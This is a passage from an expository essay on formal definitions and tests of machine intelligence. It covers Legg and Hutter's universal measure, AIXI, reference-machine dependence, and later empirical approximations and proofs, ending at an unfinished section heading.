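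Legg and Hutter describe a very basic learner that keeps a table of each observation it has seen, each action it took in response and the rewards that followed. When an observation comes up again, it takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action the other 10%. It would play chess very badly. But many environments, including some of the simplest, have regularities that the table can capture, so this learner beats both the random agent and Deep Blue.

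The table learner has obvious limits. In an environment that rewards the agent only for changing its previous action, the best policy is to alternate between "up" and "down". The agent observes only its reward, and its table has no column for its previous action, so it can't learn to alternate. An agent whose table covers the last two rounds can learn this policy.

Even with the longer memory, an agent that considers only its next reward fails in an environment modelled on a playground slide. In round k, resting at the bottom gives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴, while climbing gives none but lets the agent slide down in the next round for a much bigger reward. Climbing and then sliding yields more than five times as much as resting twice, but the short-sighted agent nearly always rests. Legg and Hutter's next agent climbs because it adds up its estimated rewards for two rounds before choosing.

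Legg and Hutter infer that each of these learners scores higher than the one before, which is plausible, but they haven't quite proved it. An agent with a bigger table can adapt to every regularity that the smaller table captures, but it has more entries to fill and may take longer to do so. If rewards shrink quickly, the simpler learner could earn more. The ranking therefore depends on the judgement that environments where memory helps outweigh those where it only slows the agent down.

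Legg later pointed out that an agent which can only learn to predict endless strings of zeros or endless strings of ones also outscores Deep Blue, because very short programs can generate those strings. He admitted that this is counterintuitive, but argued that such cases arise only with artificial constructions like chess computers, since any human who can play chess can also predict a string of zeros. He compared "intelligence" with "energy", which physicists define in a way that doesn't fit every everyday use. He was even willing to conclude that AI as a field had gone backwards by building ever more specialised systems.

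A version of AIXI without the original's horizon or discount has the highest possible score. It starts by giving every environment the weight 2^(−K(μ)). After each round, it adjusts the weights according to how well each environment would have predicted what it has seen, and excludes environments that what it has seen contradicts. For each possible action, it then calculates the total future reward it can expect, averaged over the remaining environments, if its later choices are also the best possible, and takes the action with the highest total. No computer could run it, because it needs the value of K and would have to consider every possible future.

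AIXI maximises the same weighted average that Υ measures, so it ranks first by definition. Hutter also proved that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one, a result that can be stated without the average. But this is a modest guarantee, since neither A nor B in the opening example beats the other everywhere either.

AIXI also isn't the best agent in every environment, because no agent can be. In Hutter's example, the agent chooses between two actions in the first round. One leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and the other leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. A second environment swaps the two outcomes, and the agent can't tell which environment it is in until it has chosen. AIXI picks whichever action does better under the environment weights, so in one of the two environments it gets no reward after the first round.

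Legg and Hutter don't claim to know where humans belong in this ranking. People should do well in very simple environments, but it is hard to say how they would do in more complex ones, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses and a typical computable environment is nothing like the ones people live in. They suggest that a human's universal intelligence may be "not that high" compared with some learning algorithms. This is odd for a definition distilled from what psychologists say about people, but it suggests that they didn't design the measure to favour humans.

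### The case for a property

Legg and Hutter had already written in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) that practically all definitions treat intelligence as "a property of an entity which is interacting with an external environment". Their 2007 formula makes this precise. Once someone has fixed the reference machine, the score Υ(π) depends only on the agent π. Two exact duplicates have the same score, even if one is alone in the universe. The agent's success in each environment is like a key's power to open one type of lock, and the score is a weighted sum of these successes.

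An agent's universal intelligence stays the same whatever other agents can do, unlike a person's IQ, which measures how they did relative to some group. Psychologists set the average IQ at 100, so if everyone else improved and the psychologists recalculated the average, that person's IQ would fall. Legg and Hutter thought such a scale would be useless for machines, because some may outperform others by orders of magnitude and their typical performance keeps changing.

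Legg and Hutter also say that their measure "does not depend on any subjective criteria" and is not at all anthropocentric. Unlike the Turing test, it has no judge, and its weights come from the theory of computation, which seems more neutral than anyone's view of which abilities matter. The general models of computation that mathematicians have proposed can all compute the same things, which suggests that the idea of computability isn't a product of one culture.

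The property Legg and Hutter define concerns only behaviour. They wouldn't exclude a machine that looks up stored replies, provided it succeeded in a huge range of environments. The philosopher Ned Block had used such a machine to object to behavioural tests. On Wheeler's reading of Turing, by contrast, engineers could withdraw the word "intelligent" after looking inside the machine.

Behaviour depends on circumstances, however. Legg considers the physicist Stephen Hawking without his wheelchair and speech computer, and a child who rushes through an IQ test to get outside and play. Both would score far below their ability. He answers that calling an agent intelligent means it would do well under some reasonable test set-up, such as an oral test for a blind person or a bribe for the bored child. On this view, a bad set-up hides intelligence without removing it, just as packing protects a glass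 without making it less fragile. But this leaves "reasonable" undefined, and Legg accepts that a precise claim about measured intelligence has to specify how the test was done.

### A definition and not a test

Legg and Hutter insist that they are defining intelligence, not proposing a test for it. They compare this to the difference between defining randomness and testing for it. Roughly, mathematicians call an infinite sequence of digits random if it has no regularity that would allow a shorter description. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so statisticians run many tests, and a sequence that passes them all might still have a pattern that none of them detects.

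If mathematicians had instead defined a random sequence as one that passes those tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed, and we would have to call it random. Legg and Hutter think it is better to define the concept as cleanly as possible and accept that tests will fall short of it.

Legg and Hutter's definition is a good answer to Boring, who held that intelligence is whatever the tests test. If they are right, an evaluator who tests an agent in a thousand environments is estimating a property the agent already had, and the estimate can be wrong.

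The analogy is imperfect, because mathematicians who use different reference machines agree about which infinite sequences are random but may disagree about which of two agents is more intelligent. Changing the machine changes the Kolmogorov complexity of any string by no more than a fixed number of bits, which makes no difference for an infinite sequence.

### The concession about the reference machine

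Legg and Hutter concede that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. Such a change of machine can multiply or divide any environment's weight by at most some constant factor, and they write that this "affords us some protection".

The protection is limited because each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. In the opening example, agent A scored 0.69 and agent B scored 0.50, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose that on another machine the shortest program for the first environment is two bits longer and the other program's length is unchanged. The first weight falls from 0.7 to 0.175. A's total is now 0.9 × 0.175 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.2175, while B's is 0.5 × 0.475 = 0.2375, so B leads. A translation program between two machines can easily be hundreds of bits long.

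Legg and Hutter thought the problem was minor for several reasons. One is that highly intelligent agents cope with a wide range of environments, so moving weight between environments shouldn't affect their scores much. That seems right when comparing a very capable agent with a poor one, but it is less reassuring for two very capable agents, whose scores may be so close that a small shift reverses their ranking.

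Another reason is that the order of their simple agents was "not particularly sensitive" to natural choices of machine. Their arguments about the table learners don't mention any particular machine, which gives this claim some support. But in their 2006 paper they had warned that changing the machine could be significant for agents less complex than the machine itself, and they left this warning out of the 2007 paper.

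They also hoped to narrow the choice by allowing only simple reference machines, for example those with few internal states and symbols. Markus Müller had tried to identify the simplest machines of all, but without settling the matter. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan suggested to Legg that agents might keep their memories from one test environment to the next, so that an intelligent agent could adapt to the quirks of the machine that generated them. That might reduce the bias, but it would also turn many separate environments into one long one, whose order and length somebody would have to choose. (Theorems that show how badly a reference machine can distort the ranking came only in 2015.)

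In the thesis Legg described the measure as fully defined "for a fixed reference machine", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it involves no subjective criteria. He was more direct in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, where he called the reference machine a free parameter and "an unresolved part of the whole problem". He now thought the most natural reference point was human intelligence in a human-like environment, and said one could choose a reference machine that emphasises the kinds of environments people live in. An agent's score on such a machine would still be a fact about the agent, but Legg's reasons for choosing the machine were about the evaluators. He said that human intelligence is meaningful to us and has economic, philosophical and historical importance.

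## 2009–2013: The first attempts to turn the definition into a test

Legg and Hutter had conceded that changing the reference machine could change which of two agents scores higher. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proved that an evaluator can pick any computable environment and then construct a universal machine on which every agent's score depends almost entirely on how well it does in that environment.

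Suppose the evaluator picks chess. The new machine runs the chess environment when its program is the single digit 1. If a program begins with eleven zeros, the machine runs the rest as an ordinary universal machine would. It ignores all other programs. The new machine is still universal, because it can do everything the ordinary one can. But chess now has a one-bit program and a weight of 1/2, while all other environments together weigh at most 1/2,048. Deep Blue, which came near the bottom of Legg and Hutter's ranking, would score close to 0.5, and the simple table learner that beat it there would score almost nothing.

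In general, for any environment μ and any margin ε, however small, there is a machine on which every agent π satisfies

V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + ε.

Program lengths on such a machine still differ from those on the ordinary machine by at most a constant, so Legg and Hutter can't rely on that guarantee to exclude it, even though nobody would choose it by accident.

Even AIXI can lose first place when the machine changes. In an extended version from December 2008, Hibbard described an environment built from a table of everything AIXI might do in its first n rounds. It gives AIXI no reward in those rounds and gives some other agent the maximum. If most of the reward comes early and a new machine gives this environment half the total weight, the other agent can outscore an AIXI designed for the old machine.

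Hibbard also questioned whether simple environments should count for more at all. Occam's razor is a reason to prefer short programs when choosing an answer, but a test uses programs as questions, and longer programs tend to make harder questions. Weights can't keep growing with program length over infinitely many environments, so Hibbard proposed a minimum and a maximum length. He also proposed using an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, which would make the environments more like the physical world. The measure is then less arbitrary because it is tied to the world its evaluators live in.

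### The anytime test

Even with an agreed machine, nobody could have calculated the score, which covers infinitely many environments and endless interaction in each.

José Hernández-Orallo had already built a more modest test in the late 1990s. The C-test consisted of letter series such as a, d, g, j (the next letter is m), each with a calculated complexity, and people's results correlated strongly with their IQ scores. But in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe showed that a relatively simple program could do reasonably well on IQ tests, which made such series look unsuitable for testing machines. In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore designed an interactive test. They called it an "anytime" test because the evaluator can stop it at any moment and get a score. The score should become more accurate the longer the test runs. They meant the test to work for apes,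 people and programs of any speed.

They couldn't draw environments at random using Legg and Hutter's weights, because the same trivial ones would keep coming up. They estimated that the sixteen or so simplest environments would have about 95% of the weight. They decided never to use an environment twice, and to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure: the program's length plus the logarithm of its longest response time over a set number of rounds, so that a short program that takes hours to respond counts as complex.

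They also required that, at every point in an environment, the agent have at least two courses of action that would earn different total rewards over the next n rounds. Hutter's heaven and hell fail this condition because the agent's actions make no difference after the first choice. Draughts also fails, because a player can reach a position in which every move loses. An evaluator could still use draughts by changing the scoring, for example by scoring a loss in 45 moves higher than one in 25.

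Legg and Hutter's rewards are never negative, so an agent that keeps acting tends to collect them even if it acts at random. In a timed test, this would favour fast agents over clever ones. Averaging the rewards per round wouldn't help, because Legg and Hutter cap the total at 1, so the average would approach zero for every agent as the rounds went on. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe instead let rewards range from −1 to 1 without capping the total. They also require each environment to be balanced, meaning a random agent's expected reward is zero.

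In one of their examples, a white ball and a black ball lie in two of three cells, and the agent presses a button for one cell. It earns 1 for the white ball, −1 for the black ball and 0 for the empty cell. The environment picks at random from four arrangements. The white ball is in the first cell in two of them, and the black ball is never there. Always pressing the first button earns 0.5 per round on average, and always pressing the second or the third earns −0.25. An agent that presses buttons at random therefore averages (0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25)/3 = 0. An agent that finds the white ball and presses its button earns 1 every time. With zero as a common baseline, the evaluator can average results from different environments without rewarding an agent just for being active.

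The test adjusts both the difficulty and the time allowed as it goes on. The agent starts with an environment of the lowest complexity and a time slot of about a microsecond. After each environment, the slot grows by half, and the complexity level rises or falls by a fraction equal to half the agent's average reward. An agent that averages 0.6 at level 10 moves up to 13, and one that averages −0.6 drops to 7. An agent can't cheat by failing slightly to get back to easy environments, because dropping that far would require heavy losses, which count towards its score. According to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), both the level and the estimate of intelligence swing widely at first.

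This procedure makes the score depend heavily on speed. Suppose a person who needs at least a second per move takes a twenty-minute test in which the first environment lasts one microsecond. The test has time for about fifty environments. The first 35 take about three seconds in total, and the person scores zero in all of them, so even perfect play in the rest would give an overall score of only about 0.3. A longer test reduces this effect, and an evaluator who knows something about the person or system being tested can start with a longer time slot. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also offer a version that counts rounds instead of seconds. They suggest running both, because a poor timed score and a good untimed one would indicate a slow but intelligent agent.

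Adapting the test to the agent changes what the score means. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment weights are the same for every agent, but in the adaptive test an agent's own results influence which environments it meets. The final score is the agent's average reward, not the level it reached, so two agents can get the same score in environments of very different complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe defended the test by hypothesising that very complex environments contain many simple patterns, so a capable agent would keep earning more than a random one however high the level went. They acknowledged that they hadn't confirmed this for their own measure of complexity.

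### Twenty people against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version of the test to twenty people and to Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning program. Q-learning keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each situation. The people were doctoral students and staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

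Each test had seven exercises, set in spaces with three to nine cells, and allowed 350 moves in total. Two objects called Good and Evil moved between the cells in fixed repeating patterns, leaving positive and negative rewards behind them. The agent could see everything but had to work out which object was which. The researchers generated twenty such tests and gave each one to one person and to Q-learning. The people were given coloured squares to click on and neutral symbols, so that Evil, for example, didn't look like a skull. Unlike the full anytime test, this version ignored speed and didn't adapt to the subject.

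| | Q-learning | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean reward per move (random agent: 0) | 0.259 | 0.237 |
| Standard deviation | 0.122 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.444 | −0.257 |

The difference between the mean scores of people and Q-learning was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). Both did worse when the objects moved in more complex patterns, so the complexity measure captured some of the difficulty, although it predicted Q-learning's results better than people's. The researchers thought this might be because people remember earlier exercises, whereas the program started afresh each time.

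Insa-Cabrera and colleagues didn't conclude that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. They wrote that they don't consider it very intelligent, and that the test was probably not general enough. They put most of the blame on the environment weights. Favouring simple environments means that most patterns are very simple, and even the complex environments offer little rich interaction. They wanted more weight on environments in which agents build on earlier knowledge, deal with other agents and get reactions to what they do. (Their project, anYnt, published experiments on competition and cooperation in 2012.)

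Some features of the experiment favoured the program. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning, each in 1,000 sessions with random environments, and kept the best. The people had no comparable practice. The winning discount rate was 0.35, which means Q-learning looked only about one and a half rounds ahead, so the tasks can't have rewarded much planning. Twenty pairs of results are also too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

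Still, the researchers' reasoning is a problem for anyone who thinks the formula identifies a property of the system. They rejected the result because it conflicted with what they already believed about people and Q-learning. Legg and Hutter had allowed that people might score below some learning algorithms, so they could have accepted it as a discovery. If researchers accept only environment weights that fit their prior beliefs about who is intelligent, the test can't correct those beliefs. The first thermometers also had to agree roughly with people's sense of hot and cold, but physicists later found independent reasons to trust them. Nobody had found such a reason for any particular set of environment weights.

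### Random programs on a small machine

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness suspected that people had done no better than Q-learning because the patterns were simple and random, which suits algorithms. They also objected that the environments didn't come from a universal machine. They intended their own score, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), to stay closer to the original formula.

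Their reference machine runs a version of BF, a tiny programming language with eight instructions for moving along a tape, changing the number there, reading, writing and looping. Legg and Veness generate an environment by choosing symbols at random until the program ends. Short programs come up more often, so the sampling itself takes care of the weights, and the estimated score is just an average:

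AIQ(π) = (1/N) × (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N),

where Vᵢ is the reward that agent π earned in a single trial with the ith program. Nobody has to calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of anything. This isn't quite Legg and Hutter's weighting, because an environment that many different programs produce gets weight from all of them and not only from the shortest.

Legg and Veness discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond, never read the agent's action, or never wrote any output. They added an instruction that produces random symbols, so environments could involve chance. They let rewards range from −100 to 100 and reversed their signs depending on one random bit, which gives an agent acting at random an expected score of zero.

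They tested six agents. Random chooses its actions at random. Freq usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far, regardless of what it observes. Q(0) is the basic form of Q-learning, Q(λ) extends it by also crediting earlier actions, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI that plans by simulating possible futures. Each agent except the much slower MC-AIXI was tested on 10,000 sampled programs.

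In runs of 100,000 rounds, Random scored zero and the other agents ranked, from lowest to highest, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI, as Legg and Veness had expected. They also found that MC-AIXI scored higher when it ran more simulations before each move, which is some evidence that better planning raises the score.

In shorter runs, MC-AIXI fell in the ranking, while the other agents kept their order. It seems to learn slowly because it builds a more complex model of its environment, and Legg and Veness's first attempts to speed it up failed. The ranking therefore depended on how long the evaluator chose to run the test, even on a single reference machine.

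Legg and Veness accepted Hibbard's point that some reference machines give absurd results, but argued that a fairly simple and natural machine should behave sensibly. They noted that BF had done so, although it was the first and only machine they tried. They also changed the number of symbols on BF's tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, gave the agent longer observations, and swapped the order in which the program outputs the observation and the reward. The results were "qualitatively the same", except that agents took longer to learn when there were more possible actions and observations. Raising the limit on computing time had no measurable effect.

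If reasonable machines often produced absurd rankings, the first one Legg and Veness tried would probably have produced one too, so this is real evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Hibbard. But it is weak evidence about other machines, because all the variants kept essentially the same instructions, and an environment with a short program on one would usually have a short program on the others. Legg and Veness pointed out that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour those built from logical rules. They didn't test either, and described their result as only "one data point".

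Legg and Veness's choice of agents also made a stable ranking likely. Q(λ) includes Q(0) as a special case, and HLQ(λ) is a refinement of Q(λ). These agents resemble agent C in the opening example, which beat A under any weights. A harder test would have compared agents with different strengths, such as one good with lists and one good with logical rules. They had also chosen the settings that gave each learner its best score on the BF machine, so the ranking shows how these agents perform after being tuned to the test.

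(A more general proof that the ranking depends on the machine followed in 2015.)

### Goertzel puts the weights into the definition

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had described intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", dealt with the choice of weights by making it explicit. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, wanted a measure suited to people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised for particular goals and surroundings. He called it pragmatic general intelligence, and later restated it in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) as

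Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T).

The sum covers every combination of an environment μ, a goal g and a period of time T. The evaluator supplies two weights, ν(μ) for the environment and γ(g, μ) for the goal in that environment. The factor τ is 1 if T is a sensible length for judging that goal and 0 otherwise. V is the agent's expected reward over that period.

Legg and Hutter's environments include rewards, so their weights cover goals and surroundings together. Goertzel separates the two, so an evaluator can, for example, give "find food" a high weight in a forest and a low one in a chess club. Kolmogorov complexity is only one possible source of weights. Two evaluators may rank agents differently because they weight environments (ν) or goals (γ) differently, without either being wrong about the agents.

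In Goertzel's "efficient" version, the evaluator also divides the reward by the computational resources the agent used. If one agent earns 0.8 with four units of computing and another earns 0.6 with two, they score 0.2 and 0.3, so the second agent now ranks higher. Legg and Hutter had left resources out, partly because every real agent has to cope with limited ones. An agent that wastes its resources may therefore fail, but their measure doesn't distinguish between two agents that succeed equally well with very different amounts of computing. With both versions available, evaluators can choose whether to count resource use, depending on what they want to know.

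Leaving the weights open can make a specialist look very intelligent. Deep Blue scores close to the maximum if the weights reflect the tasks it normally faced, which is the result Legg and Hutter designed their measure to avoid. To address this, Goertzel proposed a separate measure of breadth, which uses entropy to measure how evenly an agent's success is spread over goals and environments. Entropy is highest when the spread is perfectly even. In the opening example, agent A scored 0.9 and 0.2 and agent B scored 0.5 twice. If both environments count equally and both agents use the same resources, A has the higher average, 0.55 against 0.50, but B has more breadth, 1 bit against about 0.68.

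Breadth also depends on the weights. Deep Blue would look broad to an evaluator who counted every chess opening as a separate environment and left out everything else.

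## 2015: Proof that the ranking depends on the reference machine

Legg and Veness had found a stable ranking on one small machine, but that didn't show that other machines would produce the same ranking. Changing the machine can alter a weight only by up to a constant factor. Legg and Hutter had hoped this limit would offer some protection, but even a small factor can reverse a ranking.

Suppose agent A earns 1 in one environment and 0 in another, and agent B does the reverse. On one machine, the shortest programs for these environments are 3 and 5 bits long, so A scores 2⁻³ = 1/8 and B scores 2⁻⁵ = 1/32. On another machine, the programs are 6 and 4 bits long, so A scores 1/64 and B scores 1/16. Neither environment's weight changes by more than a factor of 8, but that is enough to turn A's four-to-one lead over B into a four-to-one deficit.

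If changing the reference machine can raise or lower weights by a factor of 8, the higher-scoring agent is guaranteed to stay ahead only when its score is more than 64 times the other's, because its score can fall by a factor of 8 while the other's rises by the same factor. If the translation programs between two machines are 100 bits long, the required ratio is 2²⁰⁰, and agents worth comparing hardly ever have scores that far apart.

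The constant matters much less in prediction. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory, on which Hutter based AIXI, predicts the next digit of a sequence by considering every program that fits the digits so far and giving shorter programs more weight. Leike and Hutter explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence is at most a multiple of its Kolmogorov complexity, so changing the machine raises that limit by a fixed number of errors. A few hundred extra errors hardly matter over a million digits. Hutter accordingly tells students in his course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, that the choice of universal machine "does not matter much" for prediction.

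That reassurance applies to two fixed machines and a sequence that keeps getting longer. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that if we fix the sequence and vary the machines, the difference in complexity can be anything. Comparing two agents is like the fixed-sequence case, because each agent has one score per machine and no further data arrive to outweigh the constant.

### A trap for AIXI

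Leike and Hutter proved that changing the reference machine can move an agent from nearly the top of the scale to nearly the bottom. Their score differs slightly from the 2007 formula in that it discounts later rewards, includes some environments that may stop responding, and can count every program that produces an environment instead of only the shortest. Scores still lie between 0 and 1.

AIXI plans with environment weights, so it also depends on a reference machine. Take the AIXI built for some ordinary machine, and call its first action a. Now imagine a version of Hutter's heaven and hell in which starting with a leads to rewards of 0 for ever and starting with anything else leads to rewards of 1. Give this trap a weight of 1 − ε, and share the remaining ε among all environments in their ordinary proportions. With ε = 0.01, the scores are

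AIXI: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (at most 1) ≤ 0.01,

any agent that starts differently: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (at least 0) ≥ 0.99.

An agent that happens to avoid action a on its first move and then presses buttons at random therefore scores about a hundred times as much as AIXI.

A universal machine with roughly these weights is easy to describe. If a program begins with seven zeros, the machine runs the rest as the ordinary machine would, and it treats every other program as the trap. A random program begins with seven zeros one time in 128, so the ordinary environments have a total weight of less than 0.008. Under the 2007 formula, which counts only the shortest program, the trap's weight would be 1/2, so the gap would be between a score of less than 0.01 and one of at least 0.5. Hibbard had beaten AIXI with a table of everything AIXI might do in its first n rounds, but Leike and Hutter needed only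 its first action.

An AIXI built for the new machine would avoid the trap and rank first there. So each universal machine has its own AIXI, which is guaranteed to rank first only on that machine.

### Obedience for fear of hell

While the trap changes the test, Leike and Hutter's other main construction changes AIXI, giving it environment weights that make it follow any computable policy they choose. They call these weights the "dogmatic prior" because fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology. "Prior" here has its statistical sense of the weights an agent starts with.

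Suppose the policy is to do nothing. The construction uses an environment that behaves like one drawn at random with the ordinary weights as long as the agent does nothing. Once the agent does anything else, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever. This environment gets a weight of 1/2, and the ordinary environments share a weight of ε/2.

While the agent obeys, both alternatives produce the same observations with the same probabilities, so nothing it sees can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, the agent always considers the threat about 99% likely to be real. If it disobeys, it can expect a future reward of at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. If it obeys, it can expect whatever doing nothing would earn in the ordinary environments. As long as that is more than 0.01, obeying is its only optimal choice.

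The policy can be poor. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted binary digit, consider a policy that gets every third digit right and the others wrong. An AIXI with the matching weights will stick to it and average 1/3 per round, while an agent that guesses at random averages 1/2.

Two results about the score follow. Some computable policies score close to the lowest possible value on the ordinary machine, and the right weights will make AIXI imitate one of them for as long as the rewards matter. So an agent that maximises expected reward perfectly, by its own weights, can rank close to the bottom. Conversely, if the dogmatic weights are used for scoring, the best agent behaves almost exactly like the chosen policy, so that policy scores within ε of the maximum. This works for every computable policy, including doing nothing. (The maximum may be low on such a machine,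 because an obedient agent earns only what doing nothing would normally earn. But a heaven reserved for agents that start by doing nothing would give the idle agent at least 0.99.)

A machine can also make all agents equal if rewards count only for a fixed number of rounds, m. Suppose there are two possible actions, and the machine reads the first m digits of each program as instructions, one per round. If the digit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one, and if it is 0, the machine leaves the action alone. Every list of instructions has the same weight, so whatever an agent does, the environment receives each action equally often, and all policies have the same expected reward. The No Free Lunch theorems got this result by counting all tasks equally, but here it comes from a universal machine that gives short programs more weight. Such a machine is peculiar, however,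 because all its programs are longer than m digits. The agents also stop being equal if their lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

### Why AIXI doesn't recover

A predictor sees the next digit whatever it predicted. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so an AIXI that expects hell if it deviates from its policy never deviates and never finds out that it was wrong. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own policy, but not what reward other actions would have brought. They conclude that no theorem can limit how much a change of reference machine affects AIXI, although one does so for prediction.

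An agent that explores more can overcome its initial weights. Tor Lattimore designed one called BayesExp. Its shortfall from the best possible expected reward tends to zero on average in every environment Leike and Hutter consider, whichever machine it starts with. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) describes another, Inq, whose shortfall itself tends to zero. This standard of success seems to belong to the agent alone.

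But this is a strange standard for intelligence. The shortfall is measured against the best the agent can still do, so an agent that has fallen into hell has no shortfall, because no action would help it. Meeting the standard also requires exploring so thoroughly that the agent tries things it considers very likely to be disastrous. Catt's thesis includes a proof that any agent meeting such a standard will eventually be incapacitated. And because the standard concerns only the long run, it can't rank two agents that both meet it but learn at different speeds, which is much of what an intelligence test is for.

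### Copying AIXI's first moves

Even on a single reference machine, the score doesn't distinguish an agent that works out what to do from one that has stored the answers. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that uses a lookup table of what AIXI would do in the first k rounds, for every possible history, and then repeats one action forever. Since later rewards count for less and less, they can choose k large enough that everything after round k contributes less than ε, which puts this agent's score within ε of AIXI's.

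With a discount rate of 0.95, for example, the rewards after round 90 make up less than 1% of the total weight, so a table covering 90 rounds is enough for ε = 0.01. If the environment can give only two responses in each round, the table needs about 10²⁷ entries. The table is finite and therefore computable in the mathematical sense, even though nobody could build it and no program can work out AIXI's choices in general.

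The same argument works for the 2007 formula, which has no discount. AIXI's expected total reward is finite, so AIXI collects nearly all of it within some number of rounds. A copy that acts identically for those rounds collects the same amount in them.

Legg and Hutter had accepted that a machine with stored replies could count as intelligent if it succeeded widely enough, so this result doesn't contradict them. It does make their appeal to learning less secure. They had wanted a measure that rewards learning quickly from little data, and the table contains the results of AIXI's learning without doing any. (Chollet's definition of 2019 would count such a table against the agent.)

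### "A relative theory"

Leike and Hutter conclude in the 2015 paper that AIXI is "a relative theory", dependent on the choice of universal machine, but add that it may still serve as a gold standard for AI. Their conclusion is striking because Hutter invented AIXI and co-wrote the definition of intelligence that ranks it first.

They also call Legg and Hutter's measure "entirely subjective", which goes further than their proofs. Once someone names a machine, an agent's score on it is a fact about the agent, whether or not an evaluator likes it. The score is relative but objective, like a dumbbell's weight, which depends on the local gravity. The proofs do establish that "A is more intelligent than B" is incomplete until someone names the machine, and that almost any agent ranks near the top on some universal machine.

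Someone who wants intelligence to be a property of the agent alone therefore needs a reason to single out one reference machine, or at least a group of machines that give the same rankings.

### The search for a natural machine

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, published five years earlier, was the most determined attempt to find such a reason. It starts from a string of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, which Müller calls "nice", a random program has about a 2⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ chance of printing this string. A "bad" machine prints the string whenever its program is a single 0, and runs everything after an initial 1 as the nice machine would. On the bad machine, the chance is more than 1/2. Both machines are universal, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

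Müller noticed that the bad machine can imitate the nice one with one extra digit, while the nice machine needs the whole million-digit string to imitate the bad one. If unnatural machines are always hard to imitate, ease of imitation could define naturalness.

To make this precise, Müller used a random walk. A machine that has read part of its program is in effect a new machine, because it will treat the remaining digits differently. So we can feed a machine random digits and watch it turn into one universal machine after another. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares (the stationary distribution) would measure how natural the machines are. Averaging complexity over all machines, weighted by these shares, would then give a complexity that doesn't depend on any one machine.

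Müller proved that the walk has no stationary distribution. In one series of machines, the first turns into the second with probability 1/2, the second into the third with probability 3/4, the third into the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The walk follows this series forever with probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.29, so it may never come back. Müller compares these machines to a computer virus because each mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

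Restricting the walk to certain sets of machines does produce a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to one chosen machine whenever a chosen string appears in its program, so the walk keeps returning to that machine. But someone has to choose the string and the machine, and different choices give different distributions.

Müller also argued that every other attempt must fail. Suppose a set of machines has a stationary distribution, and a fixed computable rule renames their outputs, so that each machine prints one string where it used to print another. The renamed set also has a stationary distribution, with the same shares, and is an equally good candidate for the natural one. Renaming happens whenever people describe things in different formats. A physicist can list the positions of the particles in a gas before or after their velocities, and the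 choice may change the gas's complexity. Someone programming a maze for an agent has similar choices.

This is a strong argument against finding the right reference machine by mathematics alone. One could still choose a machine that fits something outside mathematics, such as the physical world, as Hibbard did, or human surroundings, as Legg later did. Anyone who does that can defend the choice, but has to say whose world or surroundings count.

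Hutter had suggested a more modest way to exclude bad machines in 2005, which was to admit only those that a reference machine can imitate with a short translation program. Leike and Hutter add the reverse requirement, that the new machine can also imitate the reference machine cheaply, and give upper limits for the number of extra bits their own constructions need:

| | Running the bad machine on the ordinary one | Running the ordinary machine on the bad one |
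| --- | --- | --- |
| All policies tie for m rounds | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| AIXI obeys policy π | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

Here K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes the ordinary machine imitate itself, and the other terms are the complexities of m, π and ε.

A limit on length easily excludes the first machine. If the machine makes all policies tie for 1,000 rounds, it needs 1,000 extra bits to run ordinary programs, so a limit of 100 bits would exclude it. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude. With ε = 0.01, −log₂ ε is 6.6, so about 7 extra bits are enough to run ordinary programs on it. In the other direction, "do nothing" and 0.01 add little to K(U) because both have short descriptions. A limit strict enough to exclude this machine would probably exclude most ordinary programming languages too, since translating one into another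 normally takes far more than 7 bits.

As Leike and Hutter admit, such a limit also just moves the problem to the reference machine from which the lengths are measured.

### Do ordinary machines disagree?

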